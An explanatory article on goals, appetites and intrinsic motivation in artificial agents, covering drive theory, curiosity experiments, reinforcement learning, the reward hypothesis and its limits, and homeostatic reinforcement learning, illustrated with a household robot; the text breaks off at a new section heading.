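# Goals, appetites and intrinsic motivations in artificial agents

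## What goals, appetites and intrinsic motivations are

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) defines motivation roughly as the processes that arouse behaviour and give it strength and direction. This definition suits machines as well as animals. Engineers have to decide what will motivate an artificial agent, which is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them. An agent may act to reach a set goal, to meet a recurring need, or because exploring and playing are rewarding in themselves.

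A household robot could show a goal, an appetite and an intrinsic motivation in one afternoon. Its owner asks for a cup from the kitchen, and the robot fetches it. When its battery runs low, it drives to its dock and charges. Later, with a full battery and no outstanding requests, it comes across an unfamiliar hand-cranked coffee grinder and turns the handle to see what happens.

Having the cup in the owner's hand is a goal, which is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about, and that it can reach or miss. The robot charges because of an appetite for battery charge. An appetite is a motive that grows with a deficit in some internal variable, fades when the agent makes up the deficit, and later returns. The value the agent acts to restore is the appetite's set point, and the appetite's strength at a given moment is the drive. Intrinsic motivation is motivation by an activity,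 or by what an agent learns in it, rather than by a separate outcome. The robot turns the handle out of curiosity, which is intrinsic motivation to find something out. Play is also intrinsically motivated, and in it an agent takes up goals that serve no present need.

| Motive | Directed at | What ends it | Does it return? | Can there be too much of its object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (fetch the cup) | An outcome: the cup in the owner's hand | Reaching the outcome, or giving it up | Only if someone, or some other motive, sets it again | No: the cup has arrived or it has not |
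| Appetite (recharge) | A set point: full charge | Restoring the set point | Yes, as the robot uses up its charge | Yes: charge beyond the set point is useless or harmful |
| Curiosity (handle the grinder) | Finding out what the grinder does | Familiarity | Weakly for the same object, strongly for a new one | Of novelty at one moment, yes; of knowledge, there is no obvious limit |

The entries for curiosity are less certain than the others. According to the encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives*, rats lose interest in a new object within minutes but regain it at once when given another, which fits the table. But the article also describes monkeys that spent two, four or eight hours in an empty, lighted box before they could open a small door and look out. The longer they had been confined, the more often they opened the door, which suggests that their curiosity built up with deprivation,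 much as an appetite does.

### A motivation and the goals it generates

A low battery gives the robot a reason to act, while being on the dock is a goal, a state the robot tries to reach. Luck and d'Inverno (1998) based a formal model of agents on this difference in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*. Their example is greed, which is not a goal because it specifies no state of affairs to achieve, but which may lead an agent to form the goal of robbing a bank. They define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals and that affects how it then pursues them. This definition is broader than appetite and includes hunger, fear, curiosity and greed.

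In the model, each motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed or variable. Hunger is variable, rising while the agent goes without food and falling when it feeds. The agent also has a store of known goals. It works out how far each possible set of new goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the set that would satisfy them most. It decides which goals to drop in the same way. A designer may require a motivation to pass a threshold before the agent acts on it, or may let the strongest motivation control the agent.

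Suppose that the robot's curiosity has a fixed strength of 0.5, and that its appetite for charge climbs evenly from 0 with a full battery to 1 with an empty one. If the strongest motivation takes control, the robot goes on examining the grinder until the battery is half empty, and then adopts the goal of being on the dock. (A practical design would also keep the robot there until it had charged fully, or it would shuttle back and forth around the halfway mark.)

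Luck and d'Inverno also grade agents by where their goals come from. A table that holds up a computer counts as an agent in their scheme because the user can ascribe to it the goal of supporting the computer, though they concede that the table may not actually have this goal. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is also an agent, but it is autonomous only if it has motivations from which it generates its own goals.

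A goal that serves a motive can become a motive itself. Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who observed that this sometimes happens because the agent has lost the information about why it wanted the subgoal. A robot that began visiting its dock to charge might likewise keep visiting after an engineer had fitted a permanent power supply.

*A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) lists three separate jobs for the designer: encoding drives (representing the system's needs), generating goals from those drives in the current situation, and selecting which goals to act on.

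### Why psychologists separated curiosity from appetite

The American psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s and early 1950s that all behaviour traces back to bodily needs. In Barto's summary, a physiological deficit, such as a lack of food or water, produces a primary drive, which energises behaviour. Any behaviour that reduces the deficit becomes more likely in future, so the animal learns from drive reduction as a reward. Hull used "drive" to mean the state that pushes an animal into action, which is broader than the strength of an appetite. A neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food also becomes somewhat rewarding. Hull used this effect, called secondary reinforcement, to extend the theory to behaviour that doesn't directly serve any need. The theory builds on a principle from the physiologist Walter Cannon, who coined the term "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its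 vital conditions roughly constant.

The theory explains some behaviour well. Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Principles of Motivation* describes a boy who, at age one, developed a strong craving for salt and ate it straight from the shaker. At three and a half he went into hospital for other symptoms. The staff put him on a standard diet and refused his demands for salt, and he died within days. An autopsy found deficient adrenal glands, whose hormones help the body conserve salt, so his appetite had tracked a deficit that nobody around him knew about.

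But animals without any such deficit were active too. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of latches. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, though they got no food or water as a reward. Other researchers found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach one. *Stimulation Drives* describes another experiment, in which monkeys learned to pick out red screw eyes from green ones when their only reward was that the red ones came loose and they could handle them for a few seconds.

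Barto gives evidence against one reply a follower of Hull could make, that exploring became a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. Infant rhesus monkeys likewise begin to handle objects within their first few days, according to *Stimulation Drives*. The opportunity to explore also stays rewarding without being paired with a primary reward, whereas secondary rewards lose their force unless the pairing continues.

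Some researchers kept the theory and added more drives. Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate, and K. C. Montgomery a drive to explore. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, accepted that anyone who thinks in terms of drives must include an exploratory one, but warned against multiplying drives beyond reason. Hebb was struck by an experiment in which students earned $20 a day, with room and board, for doing nothing and seeing, hearing and touching very little. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy, and some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report. One, who badly needed the money, left for hard labour at $7 or $8 a day. Hebb thought an exploratory drive would cover such behaviour if it meant a tendency to seek varied stimulation.

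White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, objected that additions of this kind would change the idea of a drive past recognition. As Barto reports the argument, hunger reflects a bodily deficit and clearly ends with eating, whereas the urge to explore has no such deficit and tapers off gradually. An increase in the urge to explore can also be rewarding, as when an animal goes looking for novelty, but in Hull's theory only a reduction in drive is rewarding. White proposed grouping exploration, manipulation and general activity under a single urge to deal effectively with the environment, which operates during waking time not taken up by hunger and other emergencies. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find the same idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that exploring is innate and stressed the pleasure of being a cause.

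Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at Toronto, kept more of the older theory. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, distinguished two forms of exploration. In specific exploration, an animal or person looks for missing information about something puzzling, and Berlyne used the word "curiosity" only for the discomfort of lacking that information. In diversive exploration, the animal seeks stimulation from any source and prefers a moderate amount of novelty, surprise or complexity, with the exact amount depending on how aroused it already is. Berlyne and colleagues let rats press bars that briefly brightened a light, and compared a familiar light change with a novel one. Rats injected with saline averaged 11.7 presses per session for the novel change and 4.8 for the familiar one. Rats given methamphetamine, a stimulant, reversed the preference,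 averaging 3.9 presses for the novel change and 9.0 for the familiar one. Berlyne's explanation was that the drug had already raised their arousal, and novelty pushed it past the most rewarding level.

Neither part of this account fully separates curiosity from appetite. A discomfort that information removes looks like a deficit, and a preferred level of novelty looks like a set point. Curiosity differs in the variable involved, which is what the animal knows or has recently sensed, and in how the preferred level changes. In 1957 Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with a simpler pattern on the walls of one loop than of the other. Rats often switched their preference from the simpler loop to the more complex one, but rarely the other way. As the animals got used to one level of complexity they came to prefer a slightly higher one, whereas body temperature does not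 tend to rise with practice in this way.

Robotics inherited this vocabulary and some of its problems. Stojanov and Kulakov (2006) complain in *On Curiosity in Intelligent Robotic Systems* that most designers treat curiosity as one more drive that animates an otherwise inert machine. They agree with the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who argued that a living thing is always doing something, so a theory of motivation has to explain why it does one thing rather than another.

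### How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that addresses Bickhard's question most directly. Its methods let an agent improve its choices through trial and error. At each step the household robot is in some state, which might include its location, whether it is holding the cup, and how much charge it has left. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. It then receives a reward, a number that the learning system uses to adjust the robot's behaviour. The designer might set the reward to 1 when the cup reaches the owner and 0 on every other step.

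The robot learns to maximise its expected return, the sum of future rewards. Most designs discount later rewards, which means that they count for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a cup that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return measured from the start. A cup that arrives on the twentieth step adds only about 0.14. The robot therefore does better by delivering the cup sooner, but stopping to charge is still worth the delay if its battery would otherwise run out before it delivers the cup.

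A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that determines the agent's action in each situation. Learning mostly means changing the policy, which is hard when almost every reward is zero. Many systems therefore learn to predict the return and treat a rise in the prediction as a reward. When the agent turns its head and the cup comes into view, the predicted return jumps, which makes the agent more likely to turn its head that way again in the same situation. Barto compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals.

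A model-free agent chooses using stored action values or tendencies, such as a tendency to turn left at a doorway where that has usually led to reward. A model-based agent predicts the outcome of each action and evaluates those outcomes. Suppose the robot watches its owner carry the dock from the hall to the study. A model-based robot can plan a route to the study at once. A model-free robot may keep driving to the hall until enough wasted trips have lowered its stored value for going there.

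Animals can sometimes change their behavior without the wasted trips. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned, while hungry, to run down an alley for food. When tested well fed, they ran slower immediately, before they could have discovered that the food was now less rewarding. A policy that didn't depend on the robot's battery level could never change in this way, so Barto splits the state into an external part and an internal part.

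### Internal signals and intrinsic reward

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually place the source of reward in the agent's environment. Barto thinks many people have misread this to mean that such agents can have only extrinsic motivation. On his reading, the "agent" is the component of a robot that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything outside that component, including the robot's battery gauge and the circuit that computes the reward. Every reward signal therefore arises inside the robot, even one triggered by a pat on the head.

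We therefore cannot tell whether a reward is intrinsic from where its signal arises. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child doing homework. If he does it to avoid punishment by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because he is after a separate outcome. If he does it for fun, his motivation is both internal and intrinsic.

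In a learning system, an extrinsic reward depends on an outcome, regardless of what the agent knows or how it tends to behave. The system computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own knowledge, skill or pattern of behaviour. A reward for charging is extrinsic, even though the gauge is inside the robot, because a given rise in charge produces the same reward however much the robot has learned. A reward for surprise is intrinsic, even though the grinder is outside the robot. The first turn of the handle produces a large reward because the robot failed to predict the noise, and the fiftieth produces almost none.

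Following Berlyne, Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. If an engineer swapped the wires of the robot's sensors and let it learn afresh, a reward for surprise would still work, but a reward for charge would not, because it has to come from the channel that carries the battery reading. By this test, neither the search for food or water nor the robot's trip to its dock is intrinsically motivated.

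The field uses the term "intrinsic motivation" more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey, classes work on maintaining a robot's internal needs as intrinsic motivation. *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas* equates intrinsic motivation with behaviour driven by internal reward. In such papers, the term may refer to appetites.

The computational and psychological definitions sometimes differ. Suppose a trainer watches a robot's prediction errors and sends it a reward whenever they shrink. The reward comes from outside, but it is intrinsic by the computational definition because it depends on what the robot knows. A psychologist would call a child's motivation extrinsic if the child learned new things to earn pocket money.

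Barto doubts that any definition will cleanly separate extrinsic from intrinsic rewards, and prefers a continuum. Rewards for things that bear directly on survival and reproduction, such as eating, are at one end. Rewards for exploration and play, which contribute less directly and less certainly, are towards the other. This continuum concerns why evolution would have favoured a reward, whereas the computational definition concerns what goes into calculating it, so they can classify the same reward differently. For example, a newly hatched animal gains an immediate advantage if its curiosity leads it to find out which of two nearby objects is a predator. The reward for finding out would be near the extrinsic end of Barto's continuum, even though it depends entirely on what the animal did not yet know.

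## The view that every motive is reward maximisation

The household robot fetches cups, charges its battery and investigates coffee grinders, and a single learning algorithm could train it to do all three. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a general claim about such motives, the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, quote his claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", which is that we can usefully understand it as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. If Sutton is right, goals, appetites and curiosity differ only in what they contribute to the reward function, the rule that computes the reward at each step. For the robot, this rule might be

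reward = a × (cup delivered) − b × (charge deficit) + c × (prediction error)

The cup term gives the robot a goal, the deficit term gives it an appetite, and the error term gives it curiosity. The weights a, b and c determine which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.01 and the battery is half empty. The deficit then reduces the reward by 0.005 per step. Ignoring discounting and further battery drain, delivering one more cup before charging increases the total reward if it delays charging by fewer than 200 steps.

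An agent with several motives and one body has to trade them off, and a single reward number lets it do this without a separate mechanism for choosing between them. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change either. Barto quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed some of the earliest curious learning systems, as writing in 1991 that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning also works for curiosity and boredom.

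Barto argues that appetites fit this view because restoring a set point is a restricted kind of optimisation, in which the agent minimises its distance from the set point. He is replying to the objection that an appetite stops once it has restored a value, whereas a reward maximiser always has reason to look for more. Someone looking for a particular website stops on finding it, but someone looking for the best-tasting wine would have to try every wine. A maximiser can carry out either search, but a system that only corrects deviations can't look for the best wine.

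The word "reward" also suggests payment from outside, which fits errands better than curiosity. But Barto points out that every reward signal arises inside the organism. He follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who uses "reward" for an object or event that makes an animal come back for more, and "reward signal" for what the animal's brain then produces. Water can trigger such a signal when the animal is thirsty, and so can a memory that nothing outside has prompted. Curiosity can therefore work through the same kind of signal as thirst. This shows that a reward function can include any of these motives, but not that every motive works through one.

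The hypothesis stretches the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use the word both for maximising return and for particular accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. If maximising return is a goal, a robot has that goal all its life and never completes it, whereas it can complete the goal of fetching a cup several times a day.

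In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made the broader proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Wang's review, also titled *Reward is Enough*, lists perception, language, social intelligence and imitation among these abilities. On this view, a kitchen robot that learned to maximise cleanliness would acquire such abilities because each would help it keep the kitchen clean. Course slides from McGill University contrast this with the usual practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as predicting the next word for language. That practice has produced great progress in specialised systems but has made them hard to combine.

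The broader claim could be false even if the reward hypothesis were true. A reward function might express a purpose perfectly, but an agent might still be unable to learn the behaviour that serves that purpose through any feasible amount of trial and error.

### Why evolution would reward more than success

Engineers write a robot's reward function, while an animal's is a product of evolution. Barto cites the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked why people want anything other than successful descendants if evolutionary success means having descendants.

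Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached this question with simulations that separated reward from fitness. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, and the agent never learns from it directly. The agent learns only from reward. The best reward function, r*, is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r, in an environment drawn at random from some set, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The candidates always include a reward for exactly what fitness measures, so r* can never do worse than that reward, and the simulations tested whether it could do better.

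One simulated world was a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Their locations changed between lives but stayed fixed within each. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added one to fitness. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

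Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst wasn't part of the fitness measure. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The size of the penalty mattered because agents that were rewarded too much for quenching their thirst didn't eat often enough.

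In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also describe a second world, where two boxes replaced the food and water. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function for this condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced its penalty.

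Agents with this reward learned their way between the boxes during the empty period, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on eating could only start learning then. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, which took ten steps on average, although walking to the other box usually took fewer.

In a third world, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The bird was a model-based agent, but its model treated what it could currently observe as the whole situation, so it expected worms in places where it had found them before. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for doing something it had not done recently:

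reward = β₁ × (just ate) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Over 10,000 steps, birds that received reward only for eating got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate about 60.5. The best reward function, with β₁ at 0.147 and β₂ at 0.989, led to about 408.7.

Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' limitations. The additional rewards compensated for the box-openers' short lives and the birds' poor model of their world. An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn the best behaviour if it had unlimited time in an unchanging world and an adequate representation of that world. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about their number of descendants. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate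 Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the idea to engineering, where a designer may do better by giving a limited agent rewards that differ from the designer's own goals.

The searches were narrow because the researchers chose in advance which features a reward function could use. The birds could evolve a taste for actions they had not taken recently only because the researchers had included that feature. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a later simulation in which rewards evolved through the births and deaths of agents. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or periodically moved, and too much food stopped evolution.

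These simulations support the reward hypothesis to the extent that a single reward function could hold an appetite for food, an appetite for water and an interest in boxes. But they also make "purpose" ambiguous. The most successful birds were maximising a reward that came mostly from variety, while the fitness score counted only worms. (Whether curiosity that emerges because it pays is merely a means is a separate dispute.)

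### A task that reward cannot express

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It is trivially true if a goal is just one fixed policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can then give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other.

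A Markov reward function computes reward only from the agent's current state and action, and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers types of task such as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies from better to worse, and proves that each type includes tasks that no such function can express.

Suppose that the household robot passes people in the hall and then on the stairs, over and over. Its owner is happy for it to keep left in both places or right in both, but not to mix the two, because people would never know which way to step. Let h(left) and h(right) be the rewards for each choice in the hall, and s(left) and s(right) the rewards on the stairs. The robot can follow four policies:

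| Hall | Stairs | Acceptable? | Reward for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | h(left) + s(left) |
| Right | Right | Yes | h(right) + s(right) |
| Left | Right | No | h(left) + s(right) |
| Right | Left | No | h(right) + s(left) |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both of the others. If keeping left throughout and keeping right throughout are both optimal, then mixing the two is also optimal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the rewards on the stairs by a constant.

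Abel and colleagues give the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. In another of their examples, the agent must always move in the same direction across a grid, but any direction is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the general rule that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the set consists of every policy that keeps to some list of allowed actions for each state. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

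Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward could not express some of these sets. Such failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The owner could reward the robot for keeping left. The robot would then behave acceptably, but the reward function would misstate what the owner wants. If new furniture made keeping left slower in both places, the robot might still keep left, even though the owner never had a preference for it.

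A better reply is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the side on which the robot last passed someone, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the robot keeps to that side and 0 when it switches. Always keeping left and always keeping right then both earn the full reward, while switching between them earns less. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that repairs the two-state example in this way.

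### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues worked out how far such repairs can go. They treat a purpose as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. They begin with four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preferences:

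- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

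Any preference that meets these conditions has a utility function, which assigns each history a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A designer can then set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds. But computing them may require remembering the entire history, which a limited agent or observer may not be able to do.

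For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It ensures that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories can therefore shrink the difference in utility between them, or leave it alone, but can't reverse it. The robot's owner breaks this condition, because keeping left on the stairs is better after keeping left in the hall and worse after keeping right. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets all five conditions.

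The dispute is then about which purposes satisfy the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that all purposes do. Completeness rules out values that can't be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice can't be. It also requires a common measure for experiences such as walking on the beach and eating breakfast. Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, and no utility function yields both preferences.

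Limits on behaviour raise a similar problem. The robot's owner might want as many cups delivered as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one a day on average. A careful routine delivers ten cups a day and breaks one, while a fast routine delivers twenty and breaks two, so the owner prefers the careful routine. But if the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays on its dock when it comes up heads, the fast routine averages ten deliveries and one breakage, which is within the limit, while the careful routine averages only five deliveries. The owner now prefers the fast routine, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

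Adding memory repairs violations of the fifth condition, including some that involve risk, but it doesn't make happiness comparable with justice or remove the reversal over breakages. Defenders can also reply that a purpose that violates the first four conditions is incoherent, and that people's inconsistent choices reflect mistakes in pursuing their purposes. Bowling and colleagues make a similar distinction between a goal and the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Defenders can also ask the owner to put a value on a broken cup, which restores independence.

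The charge of incoherence is plausible for circular preferences, but less so for a limit on breakages. Such a limit is an ordinary instruction, and a penalty for each breakage replaces it with a different one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend keeping reward as one language for goals while remaining open to others. One alternative is to give the agent several rewards without combining them into a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to Silver and colleagues.

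Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem shows only that some reward function ranks the outcomes as the agent does. It doesn't show whether the agent contains such a quantity, or whether systems trained on reward come to pursue reward.

### Learning signal or ultimate aim

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that theories of natural agents ask reward to do two jobs that may not fit together. One is to serve as a simple learning signal. In a standard method, temporal-difference learning, the agent stores a value V for each state and corrects it by an error δ:

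δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a mouse hears a sound (state s) and then finds cheese (state s′), which produces a reward r of 1. If the stored values of both states were zero, the prediction error δ is 1, and the mouse learns that the sound predicts something good. For reward to teach the mouse this way, it has to be something an innate mechanism can produce. But reward is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, and people pursue goals far more complicated than finding cheese.

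One option is to identify reward with innate responses to things like food, sex and injury. These responses make good learning signals, but science and love then become only means of producing them, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggered the signal directly. Another option is to identify reward with achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. These goals are better candidates for what people ultimately want, but if people acquire them by learning, that learning seems to need an aim of its own, which would also have to be identified.

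De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a separate quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. The mind uses these signals roughly as it uses light on the retina to judge an object's distance. A signal from the button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knew its source could disregard it. Other evidence can also change the estimate, so a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

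This proposal keeps Sutton's idea that an agent maximises a single number, but the agent estimates that number from signals instead of receiving it directly. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in regulating motivation, which leaves open what, if anything, makes an estimate of it correct. Under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning still learns the right values if the signals are accurate on average. But if basic value lay in healthy eating and the signal tracked sugar, the agent would keep learning the wrong values.

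## The view that appetites keep internal states in range

The reward hypothesis allows almost anything to count as a reward, so it doesn't explain why food is rewarding and sand is not. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) propose an explanation in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In their theory, an animal has to keep variables such as its blood sugar and temperature near their set points, and an event rewards the animal to the extent that it brings them closer. They took this idea from Hull's theory of drive reduction, added an exact definition of drive, and combined the theory with reinforcement learning.

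### Reward as a fall in drive

The animal's internal state, H, is a list of numbers, one for each variable it regulates. Its set point, H*, lists the ideal values. The drive, D, is the distance between the two:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To calculate it, raise each deviation to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. When m and n are both 2, this gives ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. "Drive" is broader here than the strength of one appetite, because D combines all the animal's needs. The reward for any change is the amount by which it reduces D:

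reward = D(before) − D(after)

If an animal regulates only its energy, with a set point of 10, and n is 4 and m is 2, then D is the square of the deviation. When its energy is at 4, D is 36. A meal of 3 units raises its energy to 7 and lowers D to 9, so the reward is 27. When its energy is at 9, the same meal takes it to 12 and raises D from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3. A fixed reward for food can't change sign. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found that agents with a simple reward for capturing food did not learn to regulate their internal state.

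Keramati and Gutkin show that rewards behave in several familiar ways if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. Below the set point, a bigger meal is worth more, and any meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. The animal also avoids risk. At level 4, a certain meal of 3 units is worth 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth only 18 on average. And needs compete. If the animal is 6 units short of water as well as food, the meal reduces D from about 50.9 to 37.1, so it is worth 13.8 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. (Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, their first paper on the theory, print the condition with m greater than n. An animal built that way would value a meal less the hungrier it was.)

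In the original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. Its need would never return, so it would not have an appetite. In their version, the internal state drifts continuously, as a body uses up food, and the agent has to keep acting to stay near its set point.

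### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

Keramati and Gutkin's main result links this reward to the return that a learning agent maximises. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the second is D₁ − D₂, and the discounted return is

return = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ and as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two appearances of D₂ make −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

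return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for an endless life in which the drive stays bounded. If a life ends away from the set point after w steps, the return has a further term, −γʷD_w.

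Suppose that the animal starts with its energy at 4 and can reach 10 in two steps, either by eating twice or by first losing energy and then having an enormous meal:

| Energy level | Drive | Rewards | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 36, 9, 0 | 27, 9 | 35.1 | 36 |
| 4, 1, 10 | 36, 81, 0 | −45, 81 | 27.9 | 36 |

The direct route has the higher return only when future rewards are discounted. Otherwise, everything between the start and the end cancels out, and the two routes are equally good. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why they do.

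A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's article, in a report published by eLife, found this argument bizarre because an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C can't return to normal and so doesn't need discounting to rule out that detour. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. The need for discounting also depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive after each step would lose 9 on the direct route and 81 on the other, so it would choose the direct route without discounting.

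The household robot's reward function included a penalty of this second kind, for its charge deficit. With discounting, a penalty for drive and a reward for reducing it favour the same policy, because the returns differ only by the constant D₀ and the factor 1 − γ. The factor matters if the robot also receives a reward for delivering cups. With γ at 0.9, the penalty weighs ten times as much against the cups as the reward for reducing drive does. The reward for reducing drive may be easier to learn from. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward definitions in agents that had to learn continuous control of a body, and this one worked best.

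### Acting before the deficit

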